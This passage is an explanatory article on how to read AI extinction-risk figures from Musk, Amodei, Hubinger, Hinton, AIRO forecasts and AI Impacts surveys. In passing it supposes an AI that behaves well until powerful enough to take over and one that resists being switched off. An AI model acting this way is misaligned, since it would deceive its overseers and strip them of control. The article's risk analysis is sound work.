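| C | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Every row adds up to 100%, so all three people's estimates are coherent. Subtracting the chance of extinction from 100% gives the right chance of a good future only for C, who thinks that everything short of extinction will be good. For A, it overstates that chance by 30 percentage points. The subtraction actually gives the chance of avoiding extinction, which is 90% for all three, so the chance of a good future could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

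Readers also can't work out someone's estimate of extinction risk from a two-way split. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of turning out well can give extinction at most a 10% chance, but might give it 0.1% and expect most of the bad futures to involve nothing worse than unemployment and fraud.

In Riyadh, Musk called a good outcome "most likely" without giving it a percentage. The 80 to 90% chance that AI goes well comes from subtracting his 10 to 20% from 100%, and is not an estimate he made. A 60% chance would also fit "most likely", and so could 45% if he meant only that a great future was more probable than any other single outcome.

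### When two boxes are enough

One reasonable defence of two-way splits is that a speaker may believe the outcomes cluster at the extremes. An AI that could do nearly all the world's work and science would end most poverty and disease if it did what people wanted. If it didn't, people might have no way to stop it. On this view, a middling future is improbable because it would require such a powerful AI to make little difference, so a two-way split leaves out almost nothing.

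Musk made part of this case to CCTV. The interviewer asked how to prevent a few technology giants from monopolising the gains, which is one of the more obvious ways to end up with a mixed future. Musk answered that there would be too many robots to hoard, enough to meet every human need, because what people want is finite within reason. This argument is weak because the number of robots doesn't determine who controls them, and some goods, such as beachfront land, would stay scarce. But the answer is good evidence of Musk's own view, which seems to be that this kind of mixed outcome is very unlikely.

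The bad number is also much less ambiguous when almost no probability is left for futures between very good and very bad. Suppose someone gives 74% to a very good future, 24% to a very bad one and 2% to everything in between. The chance of catastrophe is 24%, and the chance of net harm is between 24% and 26%, depending on how much of the 2% is harmful on balance, so it hardly matters which one the speaker meant. With 50% very good, 20% very bad and 30% in between, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but the chance of net harm could be anything from 20% to 50%.

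A listener can't tell from the split alone whether the speaker holds such a view. The person with 74, 2 and 24% might round that to "75% good, 25% bad". Someone else might give the same split after assigning 35% to a very good future, 40% to a mildly good one, 15% to a mildly bad one and 10% to a very bad one. The second person thinks a mild outcome, good or bad, is more likely than not, and gives a very bad one less than half the probability the first person does.

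The speaker could make clear which meaning is intended by adding a sentence such as "I give about 2% to anything in between." Someone who divides the middle between good and bad would need to explain where the line falls, and in particular whether a rich world that people no longer control counts as good. It is better to consider the middle before choosing the other two numbers, since the number of categories people are given can affect the probabilities they assign. Both kinds of speaker also need to state a deadline, which Amodei's quoted answer lacks.

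Amodei's words are best read as giving a 25% chance to a very bad outcome, which includes extinction. His repeated "really" fits a belief that outcomes cluster at the extremes, and if he holds that belief, 25% is also close to the chance he would give to net harm. However, he was speaking on stage, and his second phrase mirrors the first, so he may have just subtracted 25 from 100.

The best reading of Musk's words is that he sees about a 90% chance of a prosperous future and about a 10% chance of AI taking humanity's place. The 10% is a probability of catastrophe, though this reading depends on a translated phrase. Amodei had given his 25% figure before the Washington event, and Musk's 10% is the low end of a range he had used since at least 2024. The 75% and 90% figures have no comparable record, and each may just be the result of subtracting the smaller number from 100%.

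## An Anthropic researcher's 10% chance of human extinction

Two weeks before Musk spoke to Chinese television, an Anthropic researcher published a number that is easier to interpret than Musk's or Amodei's. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. On 8 September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in a thread on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

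Coxon's thread had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. The marketing theory seems unlikely because the post also said there was no plan for controlling the company's future product, which would be more likely to put investors off.

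### What Hubinger specified

To compare one probability of catastrophe with another, readers need to know the event, deadline, cause, and assumed conditions for each, and whose estimate it is. Hubinger gave most of this information in two sentences.

| Part | What he supplied | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The death of all humans | Almost nothing |
| Deadline | The next decade, so until about September 2036 | Almost nothing |
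| Cause | AI | Whether people who use AI as a weapon count |
| Conditions | None | How fast AI advances and what governments do about it |
| Whose credence | His own | How many of his colleagues would give a similar number |

The event is the clearest part of this estimate, because extinction means that all humans are dead, while Amodei's "really, really badly" could describe many different futures.

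GDN Online points out that Hubinger did not say how AI might wipe people out. If terrorists released a deadly virus that an AI had designed for them, some people would blame the AI for human extinction and others would blame the terrorists. Hubinger's remark about aligning superintelligence suggests that he was mainly thinking of AI that nobody controls.

He called the risk from current models "low", so nearly all of his 10% must come from futures in which someone builds far more capable ones. The natural reading is that his number already allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, since he didn't make it conditional on someone doing so. If he thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and that AI can't kill everyone without it, his probability of extinction given superintelligence is above 20%.

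Hubinger used "we" when he said that AI *could* kill everyone, but "I personally" when he put the chance above 10%, so he attributed only the first belief to his colleagues. A headline such as "Anthropic puts extinction risk at 10%" would be wrong.

Several newsrooms joined two of Hubinger's phrases in a way that obscured which event he was giving a chance of, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10% chance that it will be able to do so. The chance that it does can't be higher than that, and might be much lower. In Hubinger's statement, "it" most naturally refers to the killing.

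### From "the next decade" to 2030

Some reports kept the number intact. For example, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* has both the "more than" and the ten years. Others lost or added something:

- CBS News left the deadline out of its headline and summary.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than" and added a condition, "without proper safeguards".
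- Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) turned Hubinger into a former employee, which was true only of Coxon.
- 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from a Chinese news site, credited the number to Coxon.

The biggest change to Hubinger's claim appears in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a newsletter article that criticizes such numbers. It quotes him correctly, but a few lines later describes his claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". That shortens the period from ten years to a little over four, even counting all of 2030.

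Extinction is less probable by 2030 than by 2036, but how much less depends on when the danger comes. If the risk were the same every year and added up to 10% over the decade, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so he would presumably put it lower. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance by the end of 2030, and expected the yearly risk to stay the same after that, would give it about 22% by September 2036.

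The earlier date may have come from Coxon's thread, where he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill us all "by the end of the decade" but gave no percentage. The two phrases are easy to mix up. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under its headline and "within the next decade" in its opening sentence. By 21 September, a columnist was asking whether to bother with a pension in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

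Specialists make this kind of mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Amodei an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But he gave that figure in Washington as the chance of things going "really, really badly", and his quoted answer included no time frame.

### Geoffrey Hinton's 10%

The day after Hubinger's post, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about it. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as saying that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to 凤凰网, he also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years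 away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 or less.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton gave CNN a range of 10 to 20% in August 2026, and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In October he repeated the range to *The Guardian*, this time for the next few decades. If he also accepts 10% for the next ten years, at least half of the risk he sees over those decades falls in the first ten years, which fits his view that the danger has moved closer.

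The *Guardian* interview was partly a reply to Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answered that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, not to make a prediction. He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

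This is a fair defence of a rough number. You wouldn't get into the car at a 3% risk either, so the warning still holds if the number is three times too high. But accepting this defence means conceding a good deal to Huang, because a number picked to convey seriousness is a poor input for any calculation in which the difference between 3% and 10% matters.

### Belief in something that can happen only once

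Humanity can die out only once, so Hubinger's number has to be a credence, and the usual way to give a credence a definite meaning is through the bets that a person finds fair. For extinction this breaks down, because nobody would be left to collect. Even a person who is certain that AI will kill everyone has no reason to pay a cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. The bet can be turned around, with a doubter paying the believer $100 now and the believer paying back a larger sum *R* in ten years if they are both still around. Leaving interest aside, a believer with credence *p* in extinction finds this fair when

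$$(1-p)\,R=100$$

*R* is about $111 for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and about $101 for someone who puts it at 1%. Interest of 4% a year would turn $100 into $148 over the same period, so a modest disagreement about interest rates could hide the whole $10 difference. The person who says 10% might also care more about having money now than the person who says 1%.

Comparing the credence with a game of chance still works, because nobody has to collect any winnings. A ball drawn blindly from a bag of ten, one of them red, has a 10% chance of being red. If Hubinger means what he wrote, he is more confident that AI will kill everyone by September 2036 than that the ball will be red.

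### "More than 10%"

Hubinger may have had a definite figure in mind, such as 15%, and said only that it was above 10%, or he may have had no definite figure. A person can be sure that 2% is too low and 80% too high without a reason to prefer 14% to 17%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For an ordinary event that people can bet on, someone whose credence runs from 10% to 30% would buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens for less than ten cents and sell it for more than thirty. At prices in between, they might do neither.

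Hubinger said "more than 10%", which gives only a lower bound. It could literally mean 99%, but someone who believed that probably wouldn't put it this way, so most readers will assume he means a figure not far above 10%. The reports that shortened it to "10%" turned his lower bound into his estimate. If his range was 10 to 30%, they reported half of its midpoint, 20%.

An imprecise credence also explains how Hinton can consistently say that nobody knows how to estimate the chance while calling 1% silly. He can rule out 1% without being able to choose between 10% and 20%.

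A range can show how uncertain an estimate is, which a single number can't. If you know that one in ten balls in a bag is red, your credence that a randomly drawn ball will be red is exactly 10%. Someone who guesses 10% for extinction might move to 3% or 40% after a month of surprising research. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But outsiders can't tell that from "10%" alone, because the same figure would be correct for the bag. A researcher who is that uncertain would do better to say "somewhere between 2 and 40%".

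### The objection that the numbers have no basis

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has measured or calculated it. A rain forecast is based on physics and a long record of past weather, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights, but there is no record of AI-caused extinctions. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They say forecasters of this risk "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that averaging the estimates doesn't help, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless.

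Some people do try to start from data, but the data settle little. One commenter under *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a chance of extinction of about 10 in a million, or 0.001%, over ten years. The commenter lowers this to about one in ten million because humans are numerous, adaptable and widespread. Hubinger's number is at least a million times higher.

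The commenter's number, unlike Hubinger's, is based on data, but none of those mammals built a machine more intelligent than itself, which is the event that worries Hubinger. Data aren't enough to support an estimate if they come from the wrong reference class. The commenter is open to much higher estimates, and someone who gave even a 1% chance to Hubinger's reasoning being right would have to abandon one in ten million, because 1% of 10% is 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

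Hubinger's number is mostly evidence about what he believes, though it would be unfair to call it pure invention. He knows more than most people about how AI systems misbehave and how well the methods for controlling them work. That knowledge supports "we do not yet have a plan" far better than any particular percentage. People who already expect AI to be dangerous are also more likely to go into his line of work.

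Tim Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, asks what a sensible estimate would look like and doubts that even an accurate one would be much use. He recalls planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what form it would take. In the 1980s and 1990s, much of that power went into laptops and game consoles, so even a correct forecast could have left the company unprepared. Harford thinks trading p(doom) estimates may likewise be a bad way to start a conversation about how to regulate AI, and that it draws attention away from nuclear war and pandemics.

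This is a good argument against relying on the number alone. A regulator who learned that the true chance was exactly 10% would still not know whether to worry about stolen models, engineered viruses or an AI that resists being switched off. The number is still useful, because how much effort to spend on any of these depends partly on how likely disaster is.

### Whether anyone can do without a number

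Defenders of such estimates often reply that refusing to give a number doesn't get rid of it, since a decision implies one anyway. Suppose a government could remove the entire risk of an AI catastrophe with a precaution that costs 1 unit, and the catastrophe would cost 50. Judged by expected value, the precaution is worth taking if

$$p\times50>1,\quad\text{that is, if } p>2\%$$

A minister who won't name any probability and also turns down the precaution has acted as if the chance were below 2%.

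The reply is right that waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and it goes badly if the catastrophe comes first. But the minister's refusal implies only an upper limit on their probability estimate, which could be 1.9% or one in ten million. It doesn't imply even that limit if the minister doubts that the precaution would work, thinks 50 is the wrong figure or has no legal power to act.

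The reply also doesn't support 10% in particular. Someone whose credence runs from 1% to 20% has the 2% threshold inside their range, so they can't decide what to do by expected value alone. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this and still object to a law that makes sense only if the chance of extinction is at least 10%. But the absence of a reliable number doesn't justify assuming that the risk is negligible.

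### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The other main reply is that forecasters can earn trust by accurately predicting smaller harms. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, tries to do this. Harford describes the project but calls it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. It involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for making experts state forecasts precisely enough to score.

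The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) are AI models. The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general capability, which at launch were two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO repeats this process every week and reports the median of the four forecasts.

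A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. The models gave these probabilities on 10 September 2026:

| Deadline | Catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Harford gives AIRO's figures for AI as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Only the first matches the table. He may have seen a later weekly update, although his figure for catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is still 8.5%. The individual models' estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute had asked a panel of human experts a similar question a few months earlier, and their estimate was only 2%.

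The models' forecasts are lower than Hubinger's estimate, and different definitions can't explain the gap. AI-caused extinction by 2036 would also count as an AI catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10% of people. Anyone who accepts a 6% chance of that catastrophe must therefore give the extinction at most 6%, well short of his "more than 10%". If Hubinger's event includes people using AI as a weapon, AIRO's "proximate cause" might be narrower than his definition, but even the forecast for catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is below 10%.

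AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Each model forecast how capable the best AI would be in March 2027, then assumed faster progress, to a level it had given a one in four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### What scoring can establish

AIRO forecasts catastrophes and also the cumulative harm from epidemics that people cause, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A cyberattack that does $220 billion in damage but kills nobody can therefore count the same as 100,000 deaths, which equates each death with $2.2 million in damage.

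Some of these forecasts about AI risk can be tested within months, when anyone will be able to score them against what happened. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave a harm a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and a lower average over many questions is better. If one forecaster keeps doing better than another on cyberattacks and smaller AI accidents, it is reasonable to give that forecaster's estimates of larger accidents more weight.

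AI forecasters already have a good record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, on the institute's benchmark. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less traditional questions.

Human forecasters' record gives some reason to worry about that. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress in AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters' strong record in geopolitics evidently didn't carry over to AI. Todd's comparison covers how fast AI improves, not how much harm it does, so it doesn't show that Hubinger's 10% is right.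 But it makes the low estimates of good general forecasters less reassuring.

Smaller harms may also be a poor guide to extinction. If AI disasters resemble earthquakes, with many small ones for every large one, counting the small ones helps estimate the chance of a large one. But an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would cause few small disasters beforehand. Two forecasters who disagree about whether such an AI is possible could put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and 20%, yet make the same predictions about every cyberattack and accident over the next five years and receive identical scores.

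Waiting until September 2036 would hardly help test the 10% estimate. Suppose one person gives extinction by then a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the outcome favours the second person by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the second had given survival a 99% chance and the first 90%. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

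## AI researchers' five-way split of good and bad outcomes

Musk, Amodei and Hubinger each gave a personal view, but thousands of AI researchers have answered a survey question about the same future, one that also allows for outcomes that are neither very good nor very bad. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full wording. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five possibilities for its overall impact on humanity "in the long run": "extremely good" (for example, people's lives quickly getting much better), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

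The five outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so a respondent whose numbers add up to 100% has given coherent probabilities. Unlike a two-way split, the list also separates catastrophe from net harm. A respondent's number for "extremely bad" is roughly their probability of catastrophe, and adding their number for "on balance bad" gives their probability that HLMI does more harm than good.

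All of these are conditional probabilities, because they assume HLMI, and the question sets no deadline.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 each. Of those with a working address, 15% (2,778 people) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. The answers are now three years old and predate a period in which AI advanced faster than most experts expected.

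Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that newer results, from 2024, were "coming soon". They were still unpublished in March 2026, according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page on a site where people bet play money on predictions. The page has shown a 69% chance that the survey's next median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes will be above 5%, a figure that could be misread as a 69% chance of extinction.

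### Five percent, nine percent and 38%

Across the 2,704 answers in 2023, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

The median is the middle respondent's answer. The mean is the credence you would reach by treating every respondent as equally likely to be right and averaging their answers. High answers pull the mean up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that one respondent in ten gave at least 25%, so that tenth alone accounts for at least 2.5 of the mean's 9 percentage points.

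The 38% is the share of respondents who answered at least 10%, not the probability of anything happening to humanity. With a threshold of 5%, the share would be 58%. The share also doesn't reflect how far above the threshold the answers were. If everyone who answered 10% had answered 20% instead, the mean would be higher, but the median would still be 5% and the share would still be 38%.

Someone who needs a probability for a calculation should therefore use the mean or the median, depending on how much weight they want to give the most worried respondents. AI Impacts notes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. The 38% is good evidence against that, because it shows that a large share of respondents gave answers above 10%.

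In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. This share of respondents is even easier to misread, because it sounds like a 68% chance that AI turns out well. The average probability was 52% for the two good outcomes combined, 21% for neutral and 27% for the two bad ones combined. Among respondents who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% still gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%.

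The 27% is the average chance respondents gave that HLMI, if developed, would do more harm than good. A third of that was for "extremely bad" outcomes, and the rest was for milder ones.

### Medians that don't add up to 100%

The survey's medians look like one researcher's answer, but they don't add up to 100%.

| Outcome | 2016 median | 2019 median | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
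| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| **Sum** | **80%** | **75%** | **60%** | **75%** | **100%** |

(The 2019 column comes from a separate survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who changed some of the wording, so its 2% is not strictly comparable with the 5% in the other years.)

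Nobody made a mistake here. The median is worked out separately for each outcome, and the person in the middle for one outcome need not be in the middle for another. Three invented people make this clear:

| | Good | Neutral | Bad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| **Median** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
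| **Mean** | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Each of the three people is confident of one outcome, but the medians make it look as if the group considers every outcome unlikely. Medians can also add up to more than 100%. If three people each split their 100% evenly between two of the same three outcomes, and each leaves out a different one, all three medians are 50% and they add up to 150%.

Means don't have this problem. If $x_{ij}$ is the probability that person *i* gives to outcome *j*, and there are *N* people, then

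$$\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_{ij}\right)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\sum_j x_{ij}\right)=\frac{1}{N}\times N\times 100\%=100\%$$

In 2023 every median was below the corresponding mean, and the five gaps add up to the missing 25 points. Thirteen of those points come from "extremely good", where some enthusiasts' very high probabilities raised the mean to 23% but left the median at 10%.

This limits how the medians can be used. To find the median chance of net harm, you have to add each person's numbers for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", then take the median of those sums. The result could be higher or lower than 20%, the sum of the two separate medians (15% and 5%). Subtracting the 5% from 100% leaves 95%, but the medians for the other four outcomes add up to only 70%. Scaling the medians up to total 100% would turn the 5% into 6.7%, which is neither the median nor the mean.

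The median can also stay the same when opinion changes. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three AI Impacts waves in the table, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. People like round numbers, and if many of them answer exactly 5%, the answers above and below that can change a good deal without moving the median.

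### A part that came out above the whole

Near the end of the 2023 survey, each respondent also received one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues add the shares.

| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
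|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, since people could also use AI as a weapon. The probability researchers gave for loss of control should therefore be no higher than the one they gave for AI advances in general, but its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 points higher.

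No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. The contradiction appears only when someone treats the two averages as one person's opinion. If that person used them as betting prices, and bets could still be settled after an extinction, they would pay 19.4 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if loss of control ends humanity, and sell for 16.2 cents a ticket worth a dollar if AI ends humanity in any way. They would lose 3.2 cents immediately and never recover it, because whenever the ticket they bought pays out, so does the one they sold. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against a group whose members may all be coherent.

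The same thing had happened in 2022, and AI Impacts suggested two explanations. One was noise, since different random subsets of people had answered. The other was the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits their picture of such things. Unlike "future AI advances", the phrase "human inability to control" AI describes how the disaster happens.

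Chance was a reasonable explanation for the gap between the means in 2022, but it is much less convincing for 2023. In 2022, only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the one about control, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as that year's about one time in twelve. The 2023 gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, based on the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. So the narrower wording probably raised the answers, and some people who got the general question would have given a higher number if they had been asked the narrower one.

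The survey's dates show a larger inconsistency of this kind. Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job that way too. But respondents asked about tasks gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. The survey's dates and probabilities therefore depend partly on how the questions were worded, though Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

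### The pull towards equal shares

The general question about extinction or disempowerment had a mean of 16.2%, while "extremely bad" in the five-way split had a mean of 9%. This is strange, because most people would count extinction or permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, and the general question doesn't even assume that HLMI will exist.

A difference in who answered can't explain the higher average either. Nearly everyone did the split, and a random half of them also got the general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their average for that question could be higher only if at least some of them gave extinction or disempowerment a higher number than they gave "extremely bad".

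One possible reason is partition dependence, meaning that the probability people give to an event depends on how many alternatives they see. In an example from *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025), people give a much higher probability that the S&P 500 index will end the year above 7,000 when the only alternative is "below 7,000" than when that alternative is divided into "below 6,500" and "between 6,500 and 7,000".

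Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little for what they believe. The starting point is 50% with two outcomes and 20% with five. In the paper's five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

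Wording can imply a list of outcomes without stating it. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested that the candidate either would or wouldn't get it, and 23% when it suggested one winner among several applicants. Ding and Feldman repeated this and three related experiments with 603 Americans. Most of the effects appeared again but were weaker than in the original, and one experiment gave no consistent support for the effect.

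A simple formula makes it possible to test this explanation on the AI survey. Suppose that a person's answer is a mixture of an equal share and their real belief *b*, with weight *w* on the equal share. With *M* outcomes,

$$\text{answer}=w\times\frac{1}{M}+(1-w)\times b$$

The split has five outcomes. The direct question suggests two, that the disaster happens or that it doesn't. If *w* and *b* are the same for both, then

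$$9\%=0.20\,w+(1-w)\,b\qquad\text{and}\qquad 16.2\%=0.50\,w+(1-w)\,b$$

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.30*w* = 7.2%, so *w* is 24% and *b* is about 5.5%. On this account, the researchers' true average estimate of the risk was about 5.5%, and both ways of asking inflated it, with the direct question inflating it more.

A weight of 24% isn't absurd, but the formula has two unknowns and was fitted to only two numbers, so the good fit proves little. It also fits the rest of the data badly. If everyone's answer were pulled 24% of the way towards 50%, nobody would answer the direct question with less than 12%, but at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less.

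The pull might instead affect only some people, but this would require a pattern of direct answers that is hard to believe. Suppose 24% of respondents had no idea and answered 20% in the split and 50% to the direct question, while the rest averaged 5.5% both times. The means would again be 9% and 16.2%. But the median direct answer was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned only 19 points, so the top quarter must begin at 24% or lower. Nearly everyone in that quarter must then have answered exactly 50%, leaving almost nobody at 30% or 80%.

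The 2022 results are a bigger problem for this explanation. Respondents that year saw the same two questions with the same numbers of outcomes, so the pull should have been about as strong. But the mean was 14% in the split and 15.7% for the direct question, a gap of 1.7 points compared with 7.2 in 2023. Because only 149 people answered the direct question, the real gap could have been around five points. Still, the split mean fell by five points from 2022 to 2023 while the direct mean hardly changed, and the number of outcomes can't explain that because it was the same in both years. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which may have contributed.

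Differences in wording could also produce part of the gap. The split asks about HLMI's *overall* impact. A respondent who expects, as Musk seems to, a rich and pleasant world that people no longer control might count it as good in the split but as disempowerment in the direct question. That person could give the direct question the higher number without contradicting themselves. The direct question also came near the end, after many respondents had rated how worrying various AI dangers were.

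Partition dependence probably accounts for some of the difference between 9% and 16.2%, but the survey can't show how much. Measuring its effect would require randomly assigning researchers to see either two outcomes or five, with everything else the same. Comparisons between surveys are even less help. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% after organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the general question for their audience. Their version offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, which may have affected the answers, but so may the phrase they added, the audience's decision to attend a talk on the subject, and the more than two years that had passed.

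The same bias may affect two-way splits. Someone who divides the future into "good" and "bad" starts from 50%, so if they adjust too little, they will overestimate a small chance of disaster. But using two outcomes instead of five has a modest effect compared with what can happen when people answer in odds such as "one in a million" instead of percentages.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known claim drawn from these surveys is that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of human extinction from AI. It dates to 2022, when AI Impacts reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. Rounding 48% up to half matters less than generalizing from the respondents to all AI researchers and replacing "extremely bad" with human extinction.

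The wording changed from "respondents" to "AI researchers". AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 authors. Of the 738 (17%) who replied, 559 answered this question, so the 48% represents about 270 people. Those who didn't reply may have been less worried. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 wave, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. A 40% share of respondents would then correspond to only about 20% of all researchers. By the same calculation, the 48% from 2022 would fall to about 24%.

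A bias that strong seems unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to take part out of worry. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is reassuring about the median but less so about the share above 10%, which could be too high even if the median is right.

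"Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" became "human extinction", and the assumption that HLMI will exist disappeared. Extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments.

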